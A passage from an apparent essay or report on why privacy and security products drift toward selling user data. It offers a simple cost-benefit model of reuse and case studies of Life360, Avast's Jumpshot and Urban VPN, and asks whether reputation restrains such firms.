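### Strangers who gain or lose

Sharing data about some people doesn't always harm others. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, describes an online shop that shares data with an insurer. A policy is worth $300 to some customers and $100 to the rest, and the insurer can't tell them apart. If it thinks the chance that a customer values the policy at $300 is above one in three, it earns more by charging $300. Otherwise it charges $100.

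A woman who has never used the shop has a 31% chance of being in the first group, so the insurer quotes her $100. When the shop discloses that a customer similar to her buys premium goods, the insurer raises its estimate to 37.5% and quotes her $300. The shop's policy leads to such a disclosure a quarter of the time, which costs her $18.75 on average and gains the insurer about $3. Most of her loss benefits nobody, because she won't buy the insurance at $300 if it is worth only $100 to her.

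If the shop shared nothing, the insurer would quote $300 to a man with a 35% chance. Three quarters of the time, what the shop shares lowers the insurer's estimate of his chance just enough for it to quote $100. He gains about $49 on average, though he had no say in what the shop shared.

Sun finds that the best rule would let each of them veto the use of other people's data in setting their own price. The woman would use her veto and the man wouldn't, and this outcome is better than banning the practice or leaving it alone. Unlike clicking "I agree", the veto gives the decision to the person affected rather than the person who supplied the data. The rule would be hard to apply, since the woman would need to know what the insurer would charge her with and without the data.

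Scam reports are a clearer case of sharing that helps others. *The Economics of Social Data* finds that others' sharing harms a consumer, but this result assumes that the consumer learns nothing from the shared data. Someone whose phone warns them about a number that strangers have reported does learn something. Reporting a number takes time and may reveal part of a conversation, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so there will probably be too few reports. Refusing to share can also help others, as the study of Apple's tracking rule suggested. It therefore makes little sense to encourage or restrict all data sharing alike.

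### A simple model of drift

These effects make data cheap to collect. Whether a company with a protective product then starts to reuse the data depends on what it could gain and what it risks. As a first approximation, reuse pays if

yearly gain > yearly chance of exposure × (fine + profit from customers who leave)

A hypothetical security app has ten million users and could sell their data for 50 cents per user a year, or $5 million in total. The chance of exposure is 10% a year. Exposure would lead to a $20 million fine and cause a fifth of the users to leave, each of whom would otherwise have stayed three more years.

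If the app is free and earns 50 cents a year per user from other sources, the lost profit is $3 million (2 million × $0.50 × 3). The expected cost of reuse is 10% of $23 million, or $2.3 million a year, which is less than half the $5 million annual gain. The company could expect to sell data for ten years and earn $50 million before paying the $23 million.

The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes at a time.

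| Situation | Yearly gain | Loss if exposed | Expected yearly cost | Does reuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free app | $5m | $23m | $2.3m | Yes |
| Free app that deletes data after 30 days | $1.5m | $23m | $2.3m | No |
| Subscription app earning $10 per user | $5m | $80m | $8m | No |
| Subscription app, new owner with other uses for the data | $10m | $80m | $8m | Yes |
| Subscription app facing free rivals | $5m | $44m | $4.4m | Yes |

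A subscription fee helps because the company loses more money when a customer leaves. In this example, reuse becomes unprofitable once the company earns more than $5 a year per user.

A short storage period reduces what the company has to sell. The $1.5 million figure is based on the assumption that buyers would pay much less for a month of data than for several years of it. A company can still sell data as it comes in, but deletion prevents it from changing its mind later and selling an old archive, as Avast did with records from people who had installed its software before the sales began.

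After a takeover, the new owner may have a lending or advertising business that could use the data, which doubles the gain in the fourth row. The users' contract and the software may still look the same.

Free rivals have two opposite effects on the incentive for reuse. The last row assumes that they force the company to cut its prices, so it earns only $2 per user, and that twice as many users leave after a scandal because they have alternatives. The price cut has the larger effect here, so competition makes reuse more attractive.

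The default setting also affects how much a company gains from sharing data. If users behaved like the shoppers in Pittsburgh, about 90% would leave sharing on if it was the default, but only 48% would agree to it if it was off by default. The free app's gain would then fall from about $4.5 million to $2.4 million, barely more than the expected cost. If only 17% agreed, as with Apple's prompt, the gain would be $850,000. Exposure is also less of a risk for a company that asks openly, but the company has far less data to sell.

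If the chance of exposure were 5% instead of 10%, reuse would pay even for the subscription app, because the expected cost would fall to $4 million. Researchers can inspect code that runs on a user's computer, which is how Koi caught Urban VPN within about five months, but they can't see what a company does with data on its own servers.

### Does the model fit the cases?

The free products lost little when they were exposed. Onavo Protect had no subscriptions to lose, and the Australian penalty equalled about an hour of Meta's revenue. Urban VPN was caught fairly quickly, but its extension was back in the Chrome store in less than two months.

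The formula also explains why people in fraud databases have so little protection. They aren't the vendor's customers and can't leave, and selling their data is mostly legal, so both costs in the formula are close to zero. By contrast, if Google's call filter keeps no audio, as Google says, there is no archive to sell, regardless of who owns the company or how large the fine is.

Avast is harder to explain. Jumpshot earned $7 million in 2019, and Avast later paid the FTC $16.5 million. On those figures alone, reuse was profitable unless Avast expected to be exposed within about two and a half years. The sales lasted six years. But Avast had $863 million in annual revenue. If a scandal cost it 5% of that for three years, the loss would be about $130 million, and reuse would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below roughly 5% a year.

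Avast's managers may have thought the risk was that low, or that customers wouldn't mind. They may also have been counting on Jumpshot's growth, or they may never have made the calculation. Companies don't always weigh such risks carefully, and some turn down profitable reuse because the people in charge think it is wrong. The model leaves out both possibilities.

### Life360

Life360 makes an app that shows family members each other's locations and can call for help after a car crash. Millions of parents use it to keep track of their children. *The Popular Family Safety App Life360 Is Selling Precise Location Data* (The Markup, December 2021) revealed that the company was selling data on its users' movements.

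The buyers were about a dozen data brokers, including X-Mode, which had sold data to US military contractors, and SafeGraph, whose location data Bian and colleagues used to study fraud. A former employee said Life360 sent some data as often as every 20 minutes. Its chief executive, Chris Hulls, confirmed that some partners received the data without any hashing or blurring to obscure the user. He said he knew of no case in which a partner's data had been traced back to a person, but that monitoring what partners did was "always a challenge".

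A family locator has to send locations to the company's servers, so the proportionality test would probably allow the collection itself. But the same design made Life360's sales of location data hard to detect. Brokers got the data from Life360's servers, so someone monitoring the phone's traffic would have seen only the transmissions the app needed to work. The Markup's reporting on the sales relied on people who had worked in the industry.

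According to The Markup's *Life360 Says It Will Stop Selling Precise Location Data* (2022), Life360 made $16 million from selling location data in 2020, nearly 20% of its revenue. It earned another $6 million from Arity, a driving-data company owned by the insurer Allstate. Life360 still lost $16.3 million that year, and without the location sales its loss would have roughly doubled. Chris Hulls, its chief executive, told The Markup that the data business kept the core service free for most users. Users could opt out, and he said millions had.

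Life360's *Annual Report 2021* gives $86.5 million in direct revenue. If a scandal had cut that by a fifth for three years, Life360 would have lost about $52 million. Without a fine, selling user data for $16 million a year would still have been profitable unless the chance of exposure was above 31% a year. The threshold would be higher still because only part of the lost revenue would have been profit. A company with paying customers can therefore still find data reuse attractive, especially if most of its users pay nothing.

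In January 2022, less than two months after the exposé, Life360 announced that it would stop selling precise location data to brokers. It kept two partners, Placer.ai and Arity. Placer.ai, which analyses visits to shops and other places, would get only aggregated data, such as the number of people who drove past a supermarket. Arity would continue to receive precise locations during car journeys, partly to detect crashes. The Placer.ai deal didn't cover data from Tile and Jiobit, two tracking-device makers that Life360 had announced it was buying in 2021.

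Life360 gave up very little money. It expected its three-year deal with Placer.ai to keep its data revenue at the 2021 level. In 2021, it earned $25.1 million from data sales and from finding customers for Allstate. In 2023, it reported $25.5 million in "other revenue", which it described as a modest decline from 2022, though this category may not exactly match the 2021 figure.

If a buyer would pay about as much for aggregated data, Life360 had been exposing individual families for little or no extra income. Selling individual data would then fail the necessity test, because Life360 could have funded the free service in a less intrusive way. However, Placer.ai may have paid extra to be the main partner. Hulls also didn't answer when The Markup asked which company would aggregate the data. If Placer.ai does it, a data company still receives the raw locations.

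Life360's *Annual Report* for 2024 describes a new advertising platform that uses the company's "proprietary data". Using data to sell advertising in its own app exposes users' information to fewer companies than selling their location data to brokers did, but it is still secondary use.

### Does reputation discipline security firms?

There is a serious argument that security companies don't need much regulation because their business depends on trust. A customer who buys antivirus software from a company that spies on them is worse off than if they had bought nothing. On this view, a scandal should cost the company far more than any fine, and the company should know this in advance.

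Events after the exposés support part of the argument. Avast closed Jumpshot within days of the press investigation, four years before it settled with the FTC. Its shares had lost more than £1 billion, several times what Jumpshot was worth, so investors evidently feared more than the loss of one subsidiary. Life360 also changed course before any regulator had forced it to, though The Markup later reported that US regulators had questioned the company about its data practices (*Following Markup Investigation, U.S. Regulators Questioned Life360's Data Practices*, 2022).

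But both companies had sold data for years before that. Senator Ron Wyden welcomed Life360's decision and added that it "should not have taken public shaming by journalists". Reputation can't restrain a company whose customers don't know what it is doing, and a company that worries about its reputation also has a reason to keep such sales quiet.

There is also little evidence that customers leave. In 2022, the year after the exposé, Life360 gained a record 13.1 million monthly users, an increase of 37% (Life360, 2023). It also raised prices, and by January 2023 its average revenue per paying American family group was 42% higher than a year earlier. Its user base grew another 26% in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Urban VPN's extension had a million more Chrome users in September 2026 than when Koi exposed it. Avast doesn't seem to have published how many customers it lost, but it forecast higher revenue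 soon after closing Jumpshot.

The scandals may have done damage despite these figures. Life360 might have grown faster without its scandal, and its quick retreat may have reassured people who would otherwise have left. Families also have a reason to stay, since everyone has to switch apps together. The parent who chooses the app may mind the sales less than the teenager whose movements it records.

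Some people may never have heard the news, and others may get used to losing their privacy. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people whose data had leaked in the first round were more likely than others to choose personalisation in the second. That isn't strong evidence of resignation, because a leak could happen only to people who had chosen personalisation in the first round. Their bids for the guarantee also rose by about three coins after a leak, so they hadn't stopped caring about privacy.

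Reputation seems to restrain a firm more when its customers are large, well informed and able to leave, like the businesses for which Anthropic relaxed its storage rule. The parents who installed Life360 learned what the company was selling only when a journalist reported it.
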